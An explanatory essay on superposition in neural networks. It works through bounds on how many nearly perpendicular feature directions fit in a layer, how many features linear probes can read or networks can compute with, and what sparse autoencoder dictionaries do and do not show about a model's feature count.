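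The lesson now includes a correction. Sanderson explains that the code's cost function barely penalized a few pairs of vectors for having cosines near 1 or −1, and that these pairs were hidden at the edges of the plot. Luisto describes the same fault, saying that the method minimized the average cosine, which produced good averages but strong outliers.

The argument behind the Welch bound also limits how rare the outliers can be, and it shows that "a few" is an understatement. The squares of all the entries in the table must add up to at least 10,000²/100, or one million. The diagonal contributes 10,000 and pairs between 89 and 91 degrees contribute at most about 30,000, so outliers must contribute the remaining 960,000 or so. Each pair appears twice in the table and adds at most 1 each time, so at least about 480,000 pairs must lie outside the range.

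That is still only 1% of the 50 million pairs, so it is easy to miss in a plot. Putting 100 copies of a vector on each of the 100 coordinate axes comes very close to this minimum. Then 99% of the pairs are exactly perpendicular and the other 495,000 are parallel. The optimization may well have ended up near such an arrangement, in which case it produced about 100 directions rather than 10,000.

Sanderson now thinks that such a packing isn't possible in 100 dimensions, though his correction refers to 100,000 vectors and the demonstration used 10,000. He still holds that the number of nearly perpendicular vectors grows exponentially with the dimension, and the coin-flip argument confirms this for any fixed tolerance.

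The correction also cites a viewer, Nick Yoder, who calculated that the range from 89 to 91 degrees only becomes interesting above 250,000 dimensions. That is reasonable for random vectors, but many more vectors can fit if they are chosen deliberately. In 16,384 dimensions, the width of the largest Llama 3 model, the polynomials ax + bx³ give 268 million vectors with all angles between 89.1 and 90.9 degrees.

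### Why the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma is a poor guide

Sanderson and Sun, like many others, present the exponential growth as a consequence of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. The lemma is about compressing data. In the version Luisto uses, any k points in a space of any dimension can be mapped into n dimensions, with every squared distance preserved to within a factor of 1 ± η, provided that

n > 8 ln(k)/η²

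To get nearly perpendicular vectors from the lemma, one takes N perpendicular vectors in N dimensions, adds the origin and compresses them all into n dimensions. The compression also distorts lengths, so a distance error of η can become a cosine of up to 2η/(1 − η). A cosine threshold of 1/3 therefore requires an η of 1/7, for which the lemma guarantees only six vectors in 768 dimensions. Luisto rounds η to 1/6 and gets 13.

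A cosine of 1/3 is a generous tolerance, since it allows angles down to about 70 degrees, and 768 dimensions already hold 768 exactly perpendicular directions. At a threshold of 0.1, the lemma guarantees more vectors than dimensions only above about 37,000 dimensions, and the widest model Luisto lists has 18,432. At the same threshold, choosing sign vectors one at a time gives more vectors than dimensions above about 1,620 dimensions.

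The lemma gives such weak numbers because it has to preserve the distances within any set of points, which is much more than a packing needs. Its constant matters little when compressing millions of dimensions into thousands, but at the widths of real models it determines how many directions the lemma guarantees.

In *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma*, Larsen and Nelson proved that the lemma is optimal up to constants, meaning that some sets of points can't be compressed any further without distorting distances. Their theorem doesn't show that the number of nearly perpendicular directions the lemma guarantees is the most that can fit in a space.

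The lemma guarantees a minimum number of nearly perpendicular directions, but Guha's calculation for Llama 2 7B treats that number as a maximum. The model has 4,096 dimensions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. With a tolerance of 0.0645, the formula gives 8.4 directions, and Guha concludes that the lemma "dramatically underestimates" what trained models achieve. But a guarantee of at least eight directions is consistent with the model having 32,000.

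Some pairs of token vectors don't satisfy that tolerance. Guha sets it at the average cosine between pairs plus two standard deviations. If the cosines follow a bell curve, about 2% of the pairs, or some 12 million, exceed it.

Guha then derives a replacement by optimizing sets of up to 32,000 vectors and fitting a curve to the largest cosines. For Llama 2 7B, Guha's preferred curve gives about 40 million directions, which Guha calls an upper bound. A simpler curve that fits the data almost as well gives 2.2 billion. Both curves extrapolate far beyond the sets Guha tested, and fitting a curve to an optimizer's results can't prove that no better sets exist.

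In 4,096 dimensions, the polynomials ax + bx³ + cx⁵ give 69 billion vectors with cosines of at most 0.0625, which is within Guha's tolerance. That is more than 1,000 times the supposed maximum. Guha does warn that the absolute numbers are unreliable and recommends using them only to compare models.

### Billions of concepts in 12,000 dimensions

Yoder expanded his correction into an article, which lawrenceyan posted to Hacker News as *Language Models Pack Billions of Concepts into 12k Dimensions*. The "12k" refers to GPT-3, whose vectors have 12,288 entries. If "billions" is read as the number of directions that fit, it is within the bound at 85 degrees. Yoder's estimate in the 3Blue1Brown lesson was well over 40 billion vectors and probably more than 10¹⁷, and the sign vectors guarantee 9 × 10¹⁹.

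Billions of vectors also fit at a tighter tolerance. The longer polynomials give 550 billion vectors in 8,192 of the dimensions, with all angles between 87.4 and 92.6 degrees. None of the bounds above determines whether billions fit with all angles between 89 and 91 degrees.

The article also gives a much larger number, 10²⁰⁰ vectors. A commenter on the thread, cgadski, objected that the article extrapolates to this number from a small experiment and ignores the mathematical literature on spherical codes, which studies exactly this problem. That literature includes the Kabatianskii–Levenshtein bound, which is far stronger than the Welch bound at these widths and allows fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ vectors at 85 degrees in 12,288 dimensions. At that tolerance, 10²⁰⁰ vectors would exceed it.

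A wider activation space fits many more nearly perpendicular directions, even when they are chosen at random. Suppose a model had 10 trillion random directions in 8,192 dimensions, roughly one for every token in a large training set. Each direction's largest cosine with any other would average about 0.083. For only 100,000 random directions in 768 dimensions, the width of the smallest GPT-2, that average is about 0.163. The wider model would have 100 million times as many directions, and the average would still be about half as large.

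The worst pair among the 10 trillion directions is farther from perpendicular than these averages. Its cosine would be about 0.12, so a range that covers all pairs has to include angles down to 83 degrees. Choosing sign vectors one at a time instead can keep every pair among the 10 trillion within 85 to 95 degrees.

Arranging directions carefully helps more in spaces with fewer dimensions. Among 8,000 random directions in 768 dimensions, the largest cosine is typically about 0.20, compared with the 0.082 that Luisto reached by optimization. Random directions can therefore be far from the best possible arrangement at the widths of real models.

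Whether models use this room has to be measured. Luisto measured the vectors that several older models assign to their tokens before any processing, and most of them were far from perpendicular. The average cosine between two tokens was 0.27 in GPT-2 and 0.44 in one version of BERT. Guha found cosines more tightly clustered around zero in many larger models. But each token vector may combine many features, so neither measurement shows how the feature directions are arranged.

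The article nevertheless concludes that 1,000 to 20,000 dimensions provide "more than adequate capacity for representing human knowledge and reasoning". The bound doesn't establish this, because it only counts directions and doesn't show whether a network can learn them or use several at once. Another commenter, yorwba, objected that a model also has to represent degrees of similarity. For example, it must place "cat" closer to "dog" than to "car", and small errors can reverse that order even when every unrelated pair is nearly perpendicular.

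## How many features can be read out and computed with

Any two nearly perpendicular directions overlap only slightly, but a model usually has many features active at once, and their overlaps add up. Suppose every pair of directions has a cosine of at most 0.1. One active feature then changes the reading for any other by at most 0.1. Ten active features can change it by up to 1, enough to make an absent feature look present at full strength.

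*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* gives a case where the overlap destroys information. Three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, can represent three features as long as only one is active, because ReLU removes the negative readings of the other two. If all three are active at the same strength, the vectors cancel and the layer holds only zeros, so no decoder can distinguish this case from one in which no feature is active.

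The number of features a layer can hold therefore depends on how many are active at once (the sparsity k) and on how the next layer or a researcher decodes the vector.

### Linear and nonlinear readout

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, write the activation vector as a sum of directions aⱼ, each multiplied by the strength zⱼ of its feature. A linear probe for feature i multiplies the vector by a probe vector bᵢ, so its reading is

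reading of i = zᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) + Σ zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the other features and is the interference. They ask how many dimensions d a layer needs so that all m features can be read to within an error ε on every input with at most k active features.

Results from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements, imply that on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions are enough for a nonlinear decoder to recover the strengths of m features when at most k are active. One such decoder, basis pursuit, finds the list of strengths with the smallest total absolute value among all lists that would produce the observed vector. If the directions are suitably random, that list is exactly right for every such input.

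With linear probes, on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough, and Garg and colleagues prove that at least on the order of k² log(m/k)/log k are necessary.

The proof of the first half gives each feature one of the random sign vectors from the previous section and uses the same vector as its probe. If the cosines between different vectors are all below ε/k, k active features change any reading by less than ε. Cosines that small require on the order of k² log m/ε² dimensions.

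The lower bound is harder to prove because a probe doesn't have to point in the same direction as its feature. The proof works roughly as follows:

1. Put the response of every probe to every feature in an m × m table. The entries on the diagonal are close to 1. The table's rank, the number of independent rows, is at most d.
2. If one probe responded to 2k other features with a strength above ε/k, at least k of those responses would have the same sign. An input with exactly those k features active would push the reading off by more than ε. So every probe has fewer than 2k strong responses.
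3. Link two features if either one's probe responds strongly to the other. There are so few links that, by Turán's theorem about graphs, at least m/(4k + 1) of the features have no links among themselves.
4. For those features, the table has entries close to 1 on the diagonal and at most ε/k elsewhere. By a theorem of Noga Alon, its rank must be at least of the order k² log(m/k)/log k.

For a million features with 50 active, using natural logarithms and leaving out constants, the formulas give:

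| Readout | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Nonlinear, sufficient | 500 |
| Linear, necessary | 6,300 |
| Linear, sufficient | 35,000 |

The constants matter because, with an ε of one half, the proof with random signs needs about 550,000 dimensions, more than half the number of features. The polynomial vectors from the previous section need fewer. In 65,536 dimensions, they provide 4 billion directions with cosines of at most 0.0078, so 50 active features change a reading by at most 0.39. In 4,096 dimensions, they provide 16.8 million directions, and any 15 of those features can be active at once.

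The vector can hold the information itself. It takes about 780 bits to specify which 50 of a million features are active, and Kuratov and colleagues stored 4,866 bits in a vector of 4,096 numbers. The extra dimensions are needed to read each feature with a single linear probe.

### What this says about linear probes

A layer can represent features linearly with far fewer dimensions than linear probes need to read them. Elhage and colleagues' statement that linear representations make features "linearly accessible" is therefore not true in general. A claim that linear probes can read every feature in every combination contradicts the lower bound if the layer has fewer dimensions than the bound requires. Adding a bias and a ReLU to each probe doesn't change the order of growth. Garg and colleagues prove the same lower bound for probes that only have to decide whether a feature is present.

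This bound applies to the worst combination of active features, and features are much easier to read out on ordinary inputs. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, study random directions and random sets of active features. With k active features in d dimensions, the interference is typically about √(k/d), which is 0.11 for 50 active features in 4,096 dimensions. A detection threshold of one half is 4.5 standard deviations away, so a million inactive features would produce about three false alarms per input. But someone who could choose the input could activate the 50 features that overlap most with an inactive feature, which would push its reading to about 3.

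A probe that does well on ordinary text is therefore within the bound, but its test score doesn't show how it will do on inputs designed to mislead it.

A probe can also fail on a feature that the layer represents. Suppose a single number holds two features, one as positive values and the other as negative values, and each is independently active 1% of the time. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a decoder with a ReLU is wrong only when both are active, and it accounts for 99% of the variance in each feature. The best linear probe accounts for only 50%, no matter how rare the features are.

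The angles between feature directions also don't reliably show how much the features interfere. Garg and colleagues add one long vector to every feature direction and another, nearly perpendicular to the first, to every probe. If the added vectors are three times as long as the originals, any two feature directions have a cosine of about 0.9, and each probe has a cosine of only about 0.1 with its own feature. The probes still work because each remains nearly perpendicular to all the other features, though the layer needs more dimensions. So the large average cosines that Luisto measured between token vectors in BERT don't prove that the tokens are hard to tell apart. Such arrangements are impossible if all feature and probe vectors have lengths close to 1, and the directions must then be nearly perpendicular.

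### Computing new features

A model also has to combine features. The simplest example is the AND of two features, which is active only when both are. A network could combine "this is Python code" and "this contains an error" into a feature for faulty Python code. One neuron can compute one AND, since ReLU(x + y − 1) is 1 if x and y are both 1, and 0 if either is 0. A network computes in superposition when it computes more such features than it has neurons.

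*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) uses a counting argument to limit how many ANDs a network can compute. Suppose the same architecture must be able to compute any list of m ANDs, with its parameters determining which list. Each list then needs its own parameter setting, so the parameters must have at least as many bits as it takes to specify a list, which is on the order of m log m.

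Adler and Shavit apply the same argument to rearranging features. A million features can be rearranged in 1,000,000! ways, and specifying one of them takes 18.5 million bits. A network whose 16-bit parameters can be set to carry out any rearrangement therefore needs at least 1.16 million parameters, enough to fill a square matrix 1,075 neurons wide. A limit remains even if the network may be wrong on a fixed share of inputs below one half. They find a large set of tasks that differ on so many inputs that one parameter setting still can't work for two of them.

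A layer of d neurons has about d² parameters, so a network of that width with a fixed number of layers and fixed bits per parameter can handle arbitrary lists of at most on the order of d²/log d features. For 4,096 neurons per layer, that is about 2 million features, ignoring constants.

Their construction nearly reaches this limit, using on the order of √m × log m neurons to compute m ANDs. It assigns each AND a random set of neurons, called its output channel. The weights send both inputs to that channel, and a bias of −1 cancels the signal unless both inputs are active. Averaging over the channel then weakens stray signals from overlapping channels, and a threshold removes the rest. The results are exact, so many such steps can follow one another. Features that feed more than m^¼ of the outputs need separate methods, because their channels would interfere too much. Adler and colleagues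 later found the same kind of channels in small networks trained in the ordinary way.

The basic construction allows only two active inputs. For v active inputs, the required network size grows by a factor on the order of v × 2^v × log m. With 50 active features, 2^50 alone is about 10¹⁵, so the construction is useless at that sparsity. Adler and Shavit's discussion of this exponential growth implies the same.

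### Why the published limits differ

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) gives a way to compute the AND of every pair among m features. Each neuron is connected to a random subset of the features and responds when at least two of them are active. Averaging the neurons connected to both features in a pair gives a readout of that pair's AND. If the input features are in superposition, this takes about √m neurons, ignoring powers of log m.

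There are about m²/2 pairs, so d neurons make on the order of d⁴ ANDs readable, many more than d²/log d. This is consistent with Adler and Shavit's bound because the list of all pairs is fixed, so the parameters don't have to specify it. Adler and Shavit therefore read too much into their bound when they call the number of parameters "a good estimator" of how many features a network computes. A network can compute more features than the bound suggests if the features follow a regular pattern, or far fewer if training didn't produce them.

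The ignored logarithmic factors can be very large. For inputs that are not in superposition, the theorem of Hänni and colleagues uses on the order of log⁸ m neurons for m features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* puts this at about 25 billion neurons for a million features.

Hänni and colleagues also consider circuits with many layers of gates, where small errors would build up. They alternate computing layers with layers that correct errors, and conclude that a network of width d can emulate a sparse circuit about d^1.5 features wide. The table gives the network width needed for each task, ignoring constants and assuming that few features are active.

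| Task | Width |
|---|---|
| Store m features for linear readout | log m |
| Make the ANDs of all pairs of m features readable | √m × powers of log m |
| Compute any chosen list of m ANDs, two inputs active | between √(m log m) and √m × log m |
| Emulate any sparse circuit m features wide, with many layers | m^⅔ × powers of log m |

Researchers disagree about why the last two rows differ. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, attribute this to the readout. A linear readout of more features than dimensions always leaves some error in the features' strengths, while a threshold can recover exactly which features are active. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* argues that this can't be the whole explanation, because a threshold makes any linear readout with an error below one half exact. The tasks and guarantees also differ. Adler and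 Shavit's network must be able to compute any list and be right on every allowed input. The circuit result covers all but a negligible share of inputs and has only a proof sketch. The survey's argument is convincing, so it makes little sense to treat d^1.5 and d² as rival estimates of the same capacity.

The numbers also depend on how success is defined. Li and colleagues consider the ANDs of all pairs of m features, with a separate threshold unit reading each pair from the stored vector. Success could mean that the expected number of wrong outputs goes to zero, or that all outputs are right with probability approaching 1. The first standard is stricter because pairs share features, so a single bad reading can cause errors in thousands of pairs at once. A few rare inputs can therefore keep the expected number of errors high even when nearly every input produces none.

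A pair's reading is around 0, 1 or 2, depending on how many of its features are active. Raising the threshold for detecting two active features above 1.5, the midpoint between 1 and 2, prevents more false alarms than it causes misses, because with 50 of a million features active, about 50 million pairs have one active feature and only 1,225 have two.

| Standard | Threshold at 1.5 | Best threshold |
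|---|---|---|
| Expected number of errors goes to zero | 16 k log m | 4 k log m |
| No errors, with probability approaching 1 | 8 k log m | 2 k log m |

These multiples hold when k is extremely small compared with m. For a million features with 50 active, the more general formulas give about 14,200 or 9,800 dimensions under the first standard, depending on the threshold, and 13,000 or 9,300 under the second. At this size, the choice of threshold matters more than the choice of standard, and the eightfold difference in the table shrinks to a factor of 1.5. All four requirements grow in proportion to k rather than k² because the inputs are random, not worst-case.

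### Exponentially many features

The claim that networks use exponentially many features is partly about storage and partly about computation. The storage claim is within the bound when k, the number of active features, stays fixed. Both Garg and colleagues' worst-case guarantee and Li and colleagues' results for random inputs allow the number of features to grow exponentially with the width d. The exponent is proportional to d/k² in the worst case and to d/k for random inputs, so the growth depends heavily on sparsity. With 50 active features in 4,096 dimensions, d/k² is only 1.6, so the worst-case guarantee is weak.

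The claim exceeds the bound if it is about computing arbitrary features with a fixed number of parameters. It takes 39 bits to specify which two of a million features an AND combines. The weights of a model with 8 billion 16-bit parameters could therefore specify at most 3.3 billion such combinations, even if they stored nothing else. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, the limit would be about 740 million. Both limits grow roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. They don't apply to features that follow a regular pattern, because a short rule can specify them all.

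Reading features also takes readout units, which the storage results don't count. Li and colleagues count only the width of the stored vector, but reading out the AND of every pair of a million features would take half a trillion units. Garg and colleagues point out that a next layer with d neurons can apply only d linear probes.

None of these bounds shows what a network will learn in training. In one much-discussed test, a network with 50 neurons has to apply ReLU separately to 100 sparse inputs. An early version seemed to show computation in superposition, but later work, described in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, linked the network's advantage to an unintended mixing of the inputs. Without the mixing, the network handled half the features and ignored the rest.

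*Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) changed the training objective to penalize the fourth power of each error instead of the square. Ignoring a feature completely then adds heavily to the loss, and the network learned all 100 features about equally well. Each feature used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. When the researchers copied one feature's activation pattern onto another's neurons, the output switched to the second feature in every pair they tested. This is good evidence that small networks can learn to compute in superposition, but the network computed only twice as many features as it had neurons, and only under an unusual objective.

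A successful probe does not by itself show that a network learned or uses a feature. Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights already makes the AND of every pair of features readable. A probe for "Python code AND an error" could therefore work even if the network never learned or used that combination. To show that the network uses it, a researcher has to change the feature and see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

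### What a dictionary of millions shows

Researchers find most of their candidate features with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that learn a dictionary of directions and rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. Researchers choose the number of dictionary entries before training.

Adler and Shavit write that researchers identified about 12 million interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, and that large models appear to use at least hundreds of millions. The 12 million are dictionary entries. The larger figure rests on the original researchers' belief that their list was still "orders of magnitude short". Neither figure measures how many features the model has, since a larger dictionary could split one feature into several entries and a smaller one could merge several features into one entry. The dictionary does show that millions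 of directions can help rebuild the activations, and that many of them respond to recognizable subjects.

One dictionary from the research group EleutherAI came from the small language model SmolLM2-135M, and another came from a copy of that model with random weights. Both have 64 entries per dimension, although the copy had learned nothing, so the number of entries does not reflect what the model learned. Borobia and colleagues found that even the best linear readout has more interference in the trained model's dictionary than in the copy's, at all ten layers they compared, so the arrangement of the directions does reflect something the model learned.

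They also analyzed 40 published sets of directions, 24 from sparse autoencoders and 16 from the layers of another model. Each set has a point, between 13 and 45 active features, at which some combinations contain at least one feature that no linear probe with a threshold can reliably detect. Random directions of the same number and width reach that point with 4 to 40 more active features. Some of the dictionaries normally use 64 entries at a time, so a claim that linear probes can read all their entries in every combination would contradict the bound. This is again a worst-case result, and the probes may still work on typical inputs.

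Good scores don't show that the entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary are the model's own features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites experiments in which sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests. Training on the same data from different random starting points also produces different dictionary entries.

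### What would make a count meaningful

Counting features requires a stated rule for what to count. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* proposes the packing degree, the largest number of features per dimension that a single decoder of a given kind can recover within a given error on a given distribution of inputs. For the two features that share one number, the packing degree is 2 with a ReLU decoder, but zero with linear probes if the permitted error is below half of each feature's variance. The survey also distinguishes four claims that people often make together: that a feature is readable, that its direction is the right one, that changing it changes the model's behaviour, and that it explains how the model reaches an answer. Each claim gives a different count, and only the last two concern features that the model uses.

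*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) measures how many neurons a layer would need to transmit its features without interference. Rare or weak features count for less, so 1,000 interpretable features might amount to only 50 effective ones. This measure is useful for estimating how heavily a layer uses its space, but not how many different concepts it represents.

All these measures require knowing or estimating the features. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) propose a test of whether a model has a definite set of them. They assume that every activation vector is a sum of at most K features from a fixed list of M. They prove that this list is then essentially unique, in that any smaller dictionary that describes the activations exactly must use at least 2K entries for some input.

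The theorem assumes that every combination of K features occurs in some input, with enough variety in their strengths. This is an idealization, since a million features and a K of 50 give about 10²³⁵ combinations. Under a second, more practical theorem, with suitable data and the right sparsity, a dictionary that is too small still recovers some of the true features, starting with the most common, and larger dictionaries recover more of them.

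If the theory is right, many entries in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 entries on two large embedding models, which turn texts into vectors. About 70% of the entries in the 4,096-entry dictionaries had matches in all five larger sizes. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59% of their entries. For principal component analysis, an older method of finding directions, the overlap was mostly 0% and at most 15%. In three hierarchies, including geography and biological species, the two largest sizes did best at recovering both general and specific features. Some general features disappeared as the dictionaries grew and later came back.

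This is better evidence for real features than the size of any dictionary. It suggests that roughly 2,900 of the 4,096 entries don't depend on the size the researcher chose. But M remains unknown, and the largest dictionary's entries can't be checked against a larger one. The tests also cover only embedding models, and matching entries don't prove that a model uses those features.

An estimate of M would be convincing only if the number of persistent entries leveled off as dictionaries grew, and did so at a similar number for different starting points. Even then, the estimate would include only features common enough in the researchers' texts to be found. Features that matter only in rare situations, which may be the ones a safety researcher most wants to find, would appear last.
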